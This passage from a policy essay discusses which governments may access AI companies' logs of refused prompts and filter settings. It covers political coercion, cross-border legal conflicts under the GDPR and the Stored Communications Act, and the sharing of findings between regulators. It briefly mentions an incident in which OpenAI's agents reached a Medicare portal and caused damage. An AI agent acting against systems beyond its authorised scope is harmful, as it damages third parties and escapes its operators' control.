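Political abuse is the opposite danger. A minister might dislike cartoons of himself, see from the records that an image service draws thousands a day, and suggest to the company that its filter is too weak. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views on the government's behalf, but coercion is hard to prove when it happens in a friendly telephone call. A law could require the authority to put every request to change a filter in writing and publish it within a few months. This would deter officials who care about the law. In a country where the courts don't restrain the government, not giving the authority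 any prompts would be safer.

### When several states want the same log

The image service has users in many countries, and each of their governments could demand direct access. The simplest rule, giving each authority the records of people in its own territory, would work badly for people who use software to disguise their location and wouldn't protect people from their own governments. For example, a state that punishes homosexuality could ask for local refusals labelled "sexual content".

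Opponents argue that democracies would make such demands easier to meet, because a company that has built an interface for one authority can no longer tell another that building one is impossible. Governments willing to use force already have other ways to get records, and China's rules on generative AI already require providers to give inspectors data and technical support. The new interface would probably matter most for governments that want the records but wouldn't take on the political or technical difficulty of building access themselves. Keeping prompts with a custodian in each user's own region would at least prevent any one government from using its access to reach everyone's records.

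The company may also face conflicting legal demands. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or authority's order to hand over personal data doesn't by itself justify the transfer, which normally needs a basis in an international agreement or another ground in the GDPR. The Stored Communications Act may forbid an American company to give the contents of messages to a foreign authority. US agreements with Britain and Australia lift this bar only for serious crime, so a regulator checking whether a chatbot wrongly refuses chemistry questions couldn't use them.

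Companies sometimes respond to such demands by withdrawing the protection or the product. After Britain secretly ordered Apple in early 2025 to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British users. An AI company facing a demand for prompts might withdraw its service from a small country, or stop keeping prompts there if the law allowed it.

Authorities could avoid much of the conflict by sharing findings instead of records. If the French and German regulators both want to know how often the image service mislabels refusals, one can sample the records and send the other the rate, the method and the sample size. Article 78 also lets the Commission and EU governments exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Such agreements will be easiest to reach between countries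 that already trust each other's courts.

Agents make the territorial rule less useful, because the person giving the instructions, the computer running the agent and the system it damages may be in three different countries. An Australian official investigating how OpenAI's agents reached the Medicare portal would learn little from records of refused requests from Australian users, and would need the halt records for that incident, wherever OpenAI keeps them. A law or treaty could give the country where the damage occurred a right to those records, with users' details removed. It could also let one authority lead the investigation, so that the company doesn't have to preserve and produce the same evidence under five sets of rules.
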